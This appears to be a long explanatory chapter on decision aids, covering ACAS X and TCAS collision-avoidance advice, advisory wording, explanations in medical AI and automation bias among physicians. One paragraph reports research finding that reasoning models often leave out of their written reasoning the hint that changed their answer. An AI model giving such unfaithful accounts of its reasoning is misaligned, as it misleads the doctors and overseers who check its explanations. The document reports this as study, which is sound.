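ACAS X is also steadier because it accounts for uncertain measurements by weighting a set of possible aircraft states, while TCAS uses a single best estimate of where the aircraft are. Suppose that climbing has a penalty of 20 if the pilot's own aircraft is the higher one and 60 if it is the lower one, and that descending has the reverse. Sensor noise changes the estimated chance of being higher from 55 to 45 percent. A system that used only the most likely state would calculate that reversing from "climb" to "descend" reduced the penalty by 40, more than a reversal penalty of 20. A system that weighted both states would calculate a reduction of only 4 and keep advising "climb".

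The important difference from the old TCAS rules is that a large enough danger always outweighs a finite penalty for reversing an advisory. Suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a reversal a penalty of 50, and that at some point in the descent over Überlingen the collision risk was 0.5 if the advisories held and 0.1 if they were reversed. The expected penalty would be 5,000 for holding and 1,050 for reversing. A rule requiring 100 feet of separation would block the reversal whenever the aircraft were closer than that, however large the difference in penalties. But the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the risk. A model that assumed the Tupolev would obey "climb" would have given a low collision risk for sending the Boeing down.

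### Tuning ACAS X

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the ACAS X team spent fifteen months adjusting the costs, going through nine versions. The team ran each version in simulation, compared it with TCAS on safety, disruption to traffic and acceptability to pilots, and then changed the costs to correct any problems. Much of the comparison used more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy American airports.

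The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, or about once every two seconds, while TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to start responding to an advisory. The aircraft would hardly have begun one manoeuvre before the pilot heard the opposite instruction. The reversals also didn't resolve the conflict.

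The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. This effectively bans a second reversal, which brings back some of the danger of the old rules, because ACAS X can't reverse its advice again if the other aircraft changes direction again after the first reversal. TCAS also allows only one reversal in response to the aircraft's movements. The ban is probably sensible in an encounter that lasts about half a minute, since a pilot has little time for a third manoeuvre, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital program that follows a patient for days.

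Many of the reversals followed "crossing" advisories, which tell a pilot to pass through the other aircraft's height, for example by climbing towards an aircraft above. The first version issued 54 percent more of these than TCAS, and often reversed them a few seconds later because crossing now looked like a mistake. A higher penalty for reversals would only have hidden this problem, so the team instead changed the penalties to favour crossings only when the aircraft were closing quickly in height, where a crossing may be the safest option.

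Holland and colleagues examined individual encounters and accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created a dangerous vertical chase. Otherwise, they reasoned, the system should have chosen a better first advisory. The same test would work for other aids. If a program reverses its advice when no important fact has changed, the designer should look for a fault in the original advice before making reversals harder.

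The first three versions also issued more instructions to climb or descend than TCAS did, although they issued fewer alerts overall. The team added a penalty that rose with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the aircraft's current vertical speed. After that, the system more often issued milder advisories, such as an instruction to level off.

The final version compared with TCAS as follows.

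| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near-collision | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Alerts requiring a change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer |
| Crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthenings | 6% more |

These figures come from the paper's summary table. The main text gives reductions of 68 percent in reversals and 50 percent in all alerts, though the abstract has the same figure for alerts as the table. The differences don't affect the conclusion. The first row compares risk ratios, meaning the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it, which were 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for ACAS X.

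Strengthenings increased because ACAS X starts with milder advice. It issues the least disruptive advisory that it predicts will be safe, and strengthens it if the aircraft continue to converge. TCAS often starts with a strong instruction and then relaxes it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS issued more than 9,200 instructions to level off after an earlier instruction to climb or descend, and ACAS X issued only 14. A small increase in strengthenings seems a good trade for far fewer reversals, because it is easier for a descending pilot to descend faster than to start climbing.

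In one encounter that Holland and colleagues describe, a descending aircraft met another that climbed and then levelled off. TCAS instructed the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's height, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X gave a single, slightly later instruction to level off, which the pilot had already intended to do.

The reductions in alerts and reversals probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The team tuned ACAS X on the same recorded encounters they used to measure the final version, so some of the gains may not carry over to new encounters. The records also contained only encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, so the comparison left out any encounters in which only ACAS X would have issued one. The risk estimate doesn't have this second problem, because it came from millions of computer-generated encounters.

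The simulated pilots also responded to advisories in a standard way. The results show that ACAS X gives steadier advice, but not that real pilots follow it more often. Holland and colleagues say that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but they give a risk ratio only for the last, so readers cannot tell how much safety, if any, the team gave up by penalizing reversals more heavily.

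### Advice that changes too late

TCAS version 7.1 corrected the opposite error. The engineers who wrote version 7.0 had used assumptions and their own judgement to set limits on when it could reverse an advisory, and in service some reversals came too late or not at all. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the new version looks for aircraft that continue to converge in height despite an advisory, including those that stay within 100 feet of each other. The article *TCAS RA Reversal* explains that when both aircraft have TCAS, version 7.1 monitors whether the crews are complying. If only one crew is, the system can reverse that crew's advisory.

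*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) compared the two versions in 500,000 simulated encounters based on American air traffic and found these risk ratios.

| Encounter | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow TCAS | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| One crew ignores TCAS | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

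The improvements are small because the old rules rarely made a difference. When one crew ignored TCAS, upgrading both aircraft reduced the risk by only about 2 percent. Getting both crews to follow their advisories reduced it by more than 80 percent.

The benefit also depends on the traffic. An earlier analysis used a model of European traffic and tested the reversal change without version 7.1's other changes. The risk ratio with one crew ignoring TCAS fell from 23.1 to 20.2 percent, a reduction of about 13 percent. More of the aircraft in the European model were climbing or descending, which makes their future height harder for TCAS to predict. A designer who tested the change only on American traffic might have concluded that it was hardly worth making.

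Making reversals easier can also cause near-collisions that the old version would have avoided, so Espindle and colleagues counted these separately. In encounters where one crew ignored TCAS, upgrading prevented 187 near-collisions per billion flight hours and caused 6.3, or about 30 prevented for each one caused. (The report's text puts the ratio at 3.7, which doesn't match its own rates.) Overall risk ratios would not have shown the new near-collisions. Designers need to know about them because they may share a cause that a further change could remove.

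The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, eight years after engineers first proposed a correction. Holland and colleagues say that developing and validating the new version took nearly six years, although it contained only a few changes. They describe the TCAS rules as extremely hard to modify and closely tied to the system's sensors and to the way the airspace operates. For ACAS X, engineers can calculate a new table and load it into the aircraft without rewriting the software. They still have to test the table, and because changes are easier to make, pilots may have to adapt to them more often.

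### Different answers to the same question

ACAS X finds the same values whenever it looks up the same state, but a language model may give different advice on the same case because it normally chooses its words partly at random. If a doctor enters the same patient's notes twice, it might recommend surgery the first time and waiting the second. Most language models have a setting that reduces this randomness. Even at the lowest setting, the answers may vary, because the computers running the model can round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing.

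If a model recommends surgery for a particular patient in 80 percent of runs, two doctors who each ask it once will get different advice 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A doctor who dislikes the first answer can also keep asking until the model gives one they prefer. In the log, the doctor may then appear to have followed the model's advice, even though the doctor chose which advice to follow.

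One remedy is to run the model several times and show the most common answer. With five runs, the majority would recommend surgery 94 percent of the time, and two doctors would get different advice only 11 percent of the time. The vote makes the advice more consistent, but it improves the advice only when the model is usually right about a case. When the model is usually wrong, the vote makes the advice worse. For example, if waiting is the right choice for this patient, a single run gives the right advice 20 percent of the time, and a majority of five only 6 percent.

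The disagreement can also help the doctor. A message such as "four of five runs recommended surgery" suggests that the case may be close, which a single confident recommendation would hide. It doesn't mean that surgery has an 80 percent chance of being right, because all five runs come from the same model and can share the same mistake. The designer would have to check how often the advice is right when all five runs agree and how often it is right when they split.

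The program can also save its answer and show it whenever someone reopens the case, until the patient's record changes. This stops doctors from asking repeatedly, but it can preserve a first answer that was wrong by chance. Running the program several times and saving the majority answer makes that less likely.

Checking that the AI gives the same answer to identical text is a weak test, because two doctors will rarely describe a patient in the same words. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses often shifted towards the physician's own when the chat included them. Testers should also reorder the notes, replace terms with synonyms and add irrelevant details. If the advice changes when the medical facts have not, removing randomness from the AI's output will only hide the problem.

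### Updates that move the mistakes

An update that makes an aid more accurate can still make its users' decisions less accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that people learn from experience where an aid tends to be right or wrong, and check its advice accordingly. If a new version makes mistakes in cases where the old one was reliable, people may accept its wrong advice without checking.

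Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans, 600 routine and 400 unusual. The old aid is right on every routine scan but only half of the unusual ones. The radiologists have learned this, so they accept its advice on routine scans and judge the unusual ones themselves, getting 80 percent of those right. The clinic can choose between two updates to the aid.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
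| Routine scans the aid gets right (of 600) | 600 | 540 | 594 |
| Unusual scans the aid gets right (of 400) | 200 | 340 | 260 |
| Aid alone | 800 | 880 | 854 |
| Radiologists and aid, with old habits | 920 | 860 | 914 |

Update A is the most accurate version, but it gives the worst results in the clinic. The radiologists accept its 60 new mistakes on routine scans and ignore its better advice on unusual ones. If they learned to accept its advice on both, they would get 880 scans right, still fewer than with the old version. The old version worked well because it made its mistakes on the kind of scans where the radiologists were looking for them.

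Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

If both updates get right all 200 unusual scans that the old version got right, update A's compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5 percent, and update B's is 794/800, or 99.3 percent. In tests on three high-stakes prediction tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. A larger penalty preserves more of the old version's correct answers but may leave more of its mistakes uncorrected.

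This penalty resembles the one ACAS X applies to reversals, but it doesn't discourage corrections. ACAS X penalizes every reversal, even one that corrects a mistake, while the compatibility penalty applies only when the new version gets something wrong that the old one got right. Making this distinction requires the right answers, which are available during training but not to a collision avoidance system in flight.

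The score treats all cases alike, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Sixty new mistakes on routine scans are dangerous because nobody checks those scans, whereas sixty on unusual scans might do no harm because the radiologists judge those themselves. A designer should therefore calculate compatibility separately for each kind of case, and focus on those where operators usually accept the advice. In the example, the clinic could keep the old version for routine scans and use update A for the unusual ones. That would give 920 correct decisions at first, and 940 once the radiologists learned to accept the new advice. But it would work only if the clinic could sort the scans reliably before the aid processed them.

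Pilots face a change of this kind as ACAS X enters service. Rules that the European Union (2025) adopted in February 2025 let airliners carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. The designers kept the same set of advisories, so pilots don't have to learn new instructions, but the timing is different. In the simulations by Holland and colleagues, TCAS always alerted when two level aircraft approached head-on 500 feet apart vertically, and ACAS X did not. A pilot who is used to an advisory in that situation may need to learn that silence from ACAS X doesn't mean the unit has failed.

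Replaying old cases may not reveal an update's worst new mistakes, because the situations that cause them may be too rare to appear in the records. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to search for them. A program runs two versions of a system side by side in simulation, varies events such as the movements of other aircraft, and looks for the most likely sequence in which the new version fails and the old one doesn't. The researchers used it to compare prototypes of ACAS X with TCAS, and reported the failures they found to the developers. The search can't prove that no other failures exist, but it can give the designer specific examples to correct before the update, or to show operators if correcting them would cause worse mistakes elsewhere.

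## Making advice understandable

Accurate, steady advice can still fail if the operator can't tell in time what to do, why, or when the aid is likely to be wrong. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A pilot who doesn't know which way to move the controls needs a clearer instruction. A radiologist who reads "probable cancer" understands the advice but may want reasons to check against the scan. An emergency dispatcher who has used an aid for years may need only a warning that the aid has no data on today's road closures.

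### What am I to do?

TCAS sometimes tells the pilot of a climbing aircraft only to climb more slowly. In an early version, the spoken advisory was "reduce climb, reduce climb". Arino, Vallauri and colleagues (2007) write in *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* that some crews apparently missed the word "reduce" and thought they had to climb. Version 7.0 replaced the phrase with "adjust vertical speed, adjust", but crews kept making the same mistake. The new phrase had no misleading word, but it didn't give a direction. According to IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, it was the only advisory whose spoken words didn't make clear which manoeuvre to fly. This advisory also made up nearly two-thirds of all advisories in Europe.

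Pilots therefore had to get the direction from the vertical speed dial, where a green arc marks the speeds to fly. After "climb", the arc is on the climbing side, and the pilot pulls the nose up to reach it. After an advisory to limit a climb to 1,000 feet per minute, the arc is also on the climbing side, but a pilot climbing at 2,500 has to push the nose down. In data from major European airlines, nearly all the mistakes involved limits of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute on this kind of dial. Arino and colleagues concluded that the misleading arc was the main cause, though the wording and a lack of specific training contributed.

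In two incidents, in 2003 and 2005, pilots who should have limited their climb to 1,000 feet per minute increased it to more than 6,000. In the second, the aircraft were at the same height when they passed, 1.6 nautical miles apart. The advice from TCAS was meant to produce a vertical gap of 600 feet.

To estimate the danger, Arino and colleagues counted 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which a crew responded in the wrong direction and went through its assigned altitude. From how close the aircraft came, they put the chance of a collision in each such case at 0.00141. With 3.93 million flight hours over the two years, the risk was

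15 / 3,930,000 × 0.00141 ≈ 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours

This is about one collision every 15 years in Europe, and five times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment. The 0.00141 figure is the less certain part of the estimate because none of the 15 cases ended in a collision.

Version 7.1 replaced all forms of the old advisory with "level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. The dial and the words now match, and the pilot has only one response to learn. However, the new advisory is less precise. As Espindle and colleagues explain, the old one let crews continue towards the altitude the controller had assigned. Some specialists feared that aircraft levelling off early in busy airspace would get in the way of a third aircraft.

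Espindle and colleagues replayed recorded encounters around Boston and found no case in which levelling off triggered an advisory against a third aircraft. But the change to levelling off would have affected only about 3.7 percent of advisories there, so Boston is a weak test for Europe. In Arino and colleagues' model of European traffic, third aircraft became involved equally often with the old and new advisories. The new one did slightly worse in the very rare encounters where an aircraft had one threat above and another below at the same time, because it left the aircraft fewer ways to avoid them.

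### Testing the new wording

The French air navigation service tried the new "level off" advisory on pilots in two simulator experiments in 2006. The 14 airline pilots and 12 controllers in the first experiment had no briefing or training on it, which tested whether the words made sense by themselves. In the second, 19 pilots flew from Paris to Frankfurt and back and received up to seven advisories, some old and some new.

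Pilots responded to "level off" about as quickly and firmly as to "climb" or "descend". They responded more slowly and less firmly to the old advisory. Eighteen of the 19 pilots preferred "level off", and one had no preference. One pilot responded to the old advisory by descending faster when he should have slowed his descent, and continued until his colleague warned him. He was a native English speaker, so poor English can't explain the mistake.

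Such small experiments can show that pilots understand an instruction, but not how often they will make a rare mistake. Even after 60 correct responses in a row, the true error rate could be as high as 5 percent. Computer simulations can cover far more encounters, but the simulated pilots in Arino and colleagues' model never flew in the wrong direction. The new advisory reduced the risk ratio in the model from 20.8 to 20.5 percent. This small gain came from levelling off, which is a better manoeuvre, and excludes any benefit from clearer wording.

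### What pilots did afterwards

By 2014, up to a fifth of the aircraft that had to switch to version 7.1 in Europe had done so, and monitoring had found a new mistake. *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014), from EUROCONTROL's newsletter ACAS II Bulletin, reports that some climbing pilots started to descend instead of levelling off, and some descending pilots started to climb, sometimes at significant rates. They had understood which way to correct but not where to stop. The green arc may have contributed, because it extended 300 feet per minute past level flight.

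*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), a larger study with more worrying results, compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the one its first advisory required. It used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering nine million flight hours and 1,373 advisories.

| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
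| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Wrong direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

Pilots followed about 40 percent of "level off" advisories at 8 seconds and responded to about 40 percent by increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it.

The rates of wrong-way responses don't show that the new wording failed, because the studies of the old and new wording counted different things. Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*, counts 761 "level off" advisories that lasted more than 8 seconds. If pilots flew 40 percent of them the wrong way, there were about 34 such responses per million flight hours, nine times the rate that Arino and colleagues found for the old wording. But Arino and colleagues included only crews that also went through their assigned altitude, while Drozdowski and Michalski included any increase in vertical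 speed.

The radar data also have limits, because a reading can be three seconds old and the tracking software estimates vertical speed in a way that can distort sudden changes. Some aircraft that seemed to be going the wrong way may already have been responding. The drop from 34 to 18 percent by 12 seconds fits this explanation, although the later count also leaves out advisories that had ended by then. EUROCONTROL received several comments on the method and extended the study. The 2020 figures are best treated as provisional, since there is a later edition of the full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022).

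Pilots did even worse with "climb" and "descend", following only 20 to 25 percent of them at 8 seconds. The standard was demanding, since a climb of 1,100 feet per minute counted as too weak. Still, pilots are unlikely to mistake the direction of "climb", so unclear wording can't be the only problem. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not look into the reasons. Pilots may have reacted late, flown the manoeuvre gently to protect passengers, or seen the other aircraft and decided that the advisory was unnecessary.

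"Level off" is still a better instruction than the one it replaced, because it states the manoeuvre and pilots in the simulator responded to it faster. But nobody has shown how many wrong-direction responses it prevented in service. To find out, investigators would need the same measurement from before and after the change, preferably the pilots' first control movement, as captured by flight recorders. Airlines have these recordings but, as Drozdowski and Michalski note, rarely share the results.

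### Why does the aid recommend it?

A doctor who understands a recommendation may still want a reason to believe it. An aid can provide one in several forms. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, for example with a coloured patch on an X-ray. Examples show past cases that the aid treats as similar, with their diagnoses. Written reasons state what supposedly led to the advice, such as "enlarged heart and fluid at the base of both lungs".

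Highlights show which part of an image influenced the software's advice, but not what the software detected there. A highlighted patch over the lower left lung could mean pneumonia, fluid or the shadow of a medical device. Examples let a doctor compare the patient's case with similar ones, but cases can look alike for reasons unrelated to the disease. Written reasons are the most useful of the three when their claims are specific, because a doctor can check them.

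Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested highlights on X-rays in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to judge cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard AI and from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw the highlights.

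| | Change in diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with highlights | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with highlights | −9.1 points |

The highlights should have exposed the bias, because they often fell on parts of the image unrelated to the disease. But they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is compatible with a useful benefit of several points, but not with a full recovery of the loss.

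Explaining advice with example images may be no better than highlighting parts of the image. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, explained with either highlights or comparison images. When the advice was right, about 93 percent of diagnoses were correct with highlights and 85 percent with comparison images. When it was wrong, only about a quarter were correct in either group. Neither kind of explanation protected physicians from wrong advice, but the study can't show whether explanations made them more likely to follow it, because everyone saw one.

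### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations have worked better in other tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit, sometimes the wrong one. Some people also saw the route highlighted. In easy mazes the highlighted route made little difference, but in hard ones it reduced over-reliance. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less. People also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money.

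Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by arguing that people check advice when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves and the result is worth the effort. A route through a hard maze takes a long time to find but little time to check. Highlighting an area of an X-ray doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the doctor still has to interpret the area, which is the hard part.

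A designer can make the same comparison by measuring the time operators spend for each error they catch. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases.

| What the operator does | Time per case | Errors caught per 100 cases | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole task again | 60 seconds | 9 | 11 minutes |
| Checks a useful explanation | 10 seconds | 8 | 2 minutes |
| Reads an explanation that reveals little | 10 seconds | 1 | 17 minutes |

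The figures are invented, but they show why even a short explanation can waste time. An explanation that tells operators little can also do harm if reading it makes them feel they have checked the advice.

The maze results may not carry over to professional work. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) questions how often real tasks meet the conditions under which explanations reduced over-reliance. Few clinical decisions have an answer that a doctor can verify at a glance, but some do. An aid that recommends against a drug because of an allergy can show the line in the patient's record that mentions it, and reading that line is much faster than searching the whole record. Designers should look for facts that can be checked this quickly before they try to explain how the software works.

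### A plausible reason may not be the real one

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Suppose a program advises against surgery mainly because the patient is 82, but gives poor kidney function as its reason. The doctor checks the kidney results, finds they are poor, and accepts the advice. The explanation was right about the kidneys, but it left out the patient's age, so the doctor had no chance to consider whether age should have counted so heavily.

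Testers can look for this problem by changing the input. If the program still advises against surgery when the kidney results are changed to normal, but recommends it when the age is changed to 60, the stated reason was not the one that mattered. A single case proves little because several factors may work together, so testers need to repeat this on many cases. They can then calculate how often the explanation mentions a factor that changed the advice in testing.

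Highlights can also misrepresent what a program relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced what an image-recognition program had learned with random numbers and redrew the highlights. The program no longer recognised anything, so its highlights should have changed completely. With some popular methods they barely changed, so those methods were mostly picking out edges and shapes in the picture. Grad-CAM, which medical studies often use, passed the test.

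Language models make this problem worse because they write fluent reasons for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at the answer. One hint was a remark that a professor thought a particular answer was right. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, so the reasoning usually left out what had changed the answer.

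Both models are well out of date, and the percentages may differ for current ones. A hospital can run the same test on its own system, using hints that occur in real work. One such hint is the physician's diagnosis, which seems to have influenced GPT-4's answers in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the operator does with the reason. If an aid writes that a scan shows a fracture in the third rib, a radiologist can check the rib, and it hardly matters how the aid arrived at the claim. But unfaithful reasons will mislead a radiologist who uses them to learn where the aid goes wrong. The radiologist may come to distrust it on patients with kidney disease when it actually makes more mistakes on elderly patients.

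### When is it likely to be wrong?

The most direct way to make an aid's advice understandable is to tell operators about its known weaknesses. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. In experiments with 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, the descriptions could help people catch the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. Designers have to know the weaknesses to describe them, and operators have to recognise the cases the descriptions apply to.

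Operators must also remember the warning at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 32 professional pilots, who used a tablet to choose an alternative airport after something had gone wrong in a simulated flight. The tablet showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. Before starting, the pilots learned that the system considered only information in the table.

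In one scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport an hour before the flight was due to land. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up, while the table had no column for traffic. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

They divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first had only the table. The second also received recommendations after the emergency began. The third received no recommendations, but throughout the flight the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. The fourth had these hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

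| Support | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked a factor they could have asked about, even though they knew the system didn't consider it. Yellow and red cells explained the recommendations by showing which criteria each airport failed to meet. These cells were quick to check, but they couldn't reveal a criterion that the system had left out. A warning might work better if it appeared where the pilot makes the choice, for example in a column headed "traffic" that reads "not checked" for every airport, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

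### Supporting the operator's own reasoning

The hints in this experiment were meant to avoid the problem altogether. An operator who starts from a recommendation tends to reason backward, looking for anything wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues wanted pilots to reason forward instead, from the situation to their own decision. Cognitive forcing has a similar aim but, unlike forward support, gives operators no help while they form their first opinion.

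Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed a version of this called evaluative AI, in which the aid helps operators test their own hypotheses. A doctor who suspects heart failure could ask the aid which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, then do the same for pneumonia. The doctor can see the evidence against their first idea without the aid choosing a diagnosis for them.

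Zhang and colleagues describe two other designs from medicine. One guides pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing the software's estimate of how likely a tumour is. It is set to be highly sensitive, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested areas can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. The other suggests laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about a patient who may develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, instead of only giving a risk score.

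The evidence that forward support reduces over-reliance is still thin. In the Hamburg scenario, the increase from 1 to 6 over-reliant pilots was statistically significant. The differences between recommendations alone and the two versions with hints were not, since 6 against 4 or 3 could easily happen by chance in groups of eight. The study also tested only one such scenario, and each pilot flew alone instead of in the usual crew of two. But in the group with recommendations, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves. This fits the idea that starting from a recommendation narrows what people consider.

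Hints can also mislead. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were fine. One looked more closely at Hanover because of it. Even when an aid only highlights facts, what it highlights influences the decision, so designers need to set the thresholds for highlighting as carefully as those for an alarm.

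Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with hints. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of AI support decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with only the table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots who had hints first and then a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pilots who had hints first had already picked Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan, whereas pilots with recommendations alone had to check it from the beginning.

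The advantage depends on the pilot having prepared for the emergency that occurs. Pilots took several minutes to deal with the engine failure, and in that time the aircraft moved and earlier plans went out of date. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots had prepared to land quickly at the nearest suitable airport but then needed one close to their destination.

Of the 32 pilots, 17 wanted to know exactly what the system's figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the remaining fuel included the final reserve. A clear label would answer these questions better than an explanation of the algorithm. Only three pilots wondered why the system recommended a particular airport, and four wondered how it weighted the criteria. Several also valued being able to change the criteria and see how the recommendations changed. One pilot reconsidered his choice of airport after finding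 that no change he made would get the system to recommend it.

### Inspecting advice that no one can read as rules

The designers of an aid also need to understand it, and for some aids, reading the program isn't enough. An engineer can read the TCAS rule that blocks a reversal within 100 feet. ACAS X instead uses a huge table of calculated costs. To see what it will do, its engineers draw logic plots, which map its advice for a range of situations.

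A typical plot has the time until the aircraft meet on one axis and their difference in height on the other. The engineer fixes everything else, such as both vertical speeds and the previous advisory, and colours each point by the advisory the system would issue. A small invented example, for two aircraft in level flight with no previous advisory, might look like this.

| Position of the other aircraft | 40 seconds left | 30 seconds left | 20 seconds left | 10 seconds left |
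|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 feet above | none | none | none | none |
| 300 feet above | none | descend | descend | descend |
| Same height | none | none | descend | descend |
| 300 feet below | none | climb | climb | climb |
| 800 feet below | none | none | none | none |

The "none" at 30 seconds for aircraft at the same height may be the better choice, because waiting would show which way the other aircraft goes. It looks like a mistake because a collision seems most likely there. An engineer can use the plot to find this gap, but needs the costs behind the advisories to judge whether waiting has the lower cost.

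Other patterns are more suspicious, such as a lone "climb" in an area of "descend", which would mean that a tiny change in height could flip the advice. Crossing advisories are also suspicious unless the aircraft are closing quickly in height. The engineer can redraw the plot with "climb" as the previous advisory to see where the system would reverse to "descend". Comparing plots from before and after a change in the reversal cost shows which reversals disappear, including any that were needed.

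Each plot shows only one slice of the table. Covering 20 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 5 previous advisories would take 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 plots. The plots are also drawn as if the aircraft's positions were known exactly. In flight, ACAS X averages over several possible positions, so its advice near a boundary can differ from the plot. The plots also don't show how often real aircraft get into each situation, so an engineer may notice a strange patch where no aircraft ever flies and miss a dangerous one because it is small.

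A hospital could draw similar plots for a deterioration alert by varying blood pressure and heart rate while keeping the patient's age and other measurements fixed. A doctor could then see, for example, that the alert switches off when blood pressure falls below a certain level, which would almost certainly be a fault. The method works because each axis stands for something a doctor understands. Software that diagnoses from an X-ray takes in millions of pixels, and a doctor could learn nothing from a plot of any two of them.

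## Training operators and settling who has the last word

Operators who understand an aid's advice still need to know when to doubt it and whether they may overrule it. Training can mean four different things, each addressing a different failure.

| Training | What operators do | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the aid | Learn how it works, how accurate it is and where it goes wrong | Incomprehensibility, and too much or too little trust |
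| Practice with failures | Use the aid in exercises where it sometimes gives wrong advice or misses something | Misuse |
| Practice without the aid | Do the whole job by hand | Loss of the skill needed to notice a failure and take over |
| Drills | Repeat a required response until it is quick and correct | Disuse and wrong responses when there is no time to think |

None of these fixes instability, which is a fault in the aid. At most, operators can learn how to respond when the advice changes, for example by flying a few reversals in a simulator.

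### Teaching facts about the aid

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trained doctor should have been able to identify these errors.

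Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1 percent of cases with flawed ones.

Each error probably lowered the score on its case by more than 14 points, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still. But an aid that was wrong in one case in ten would lower the average score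 by only about 3 points.

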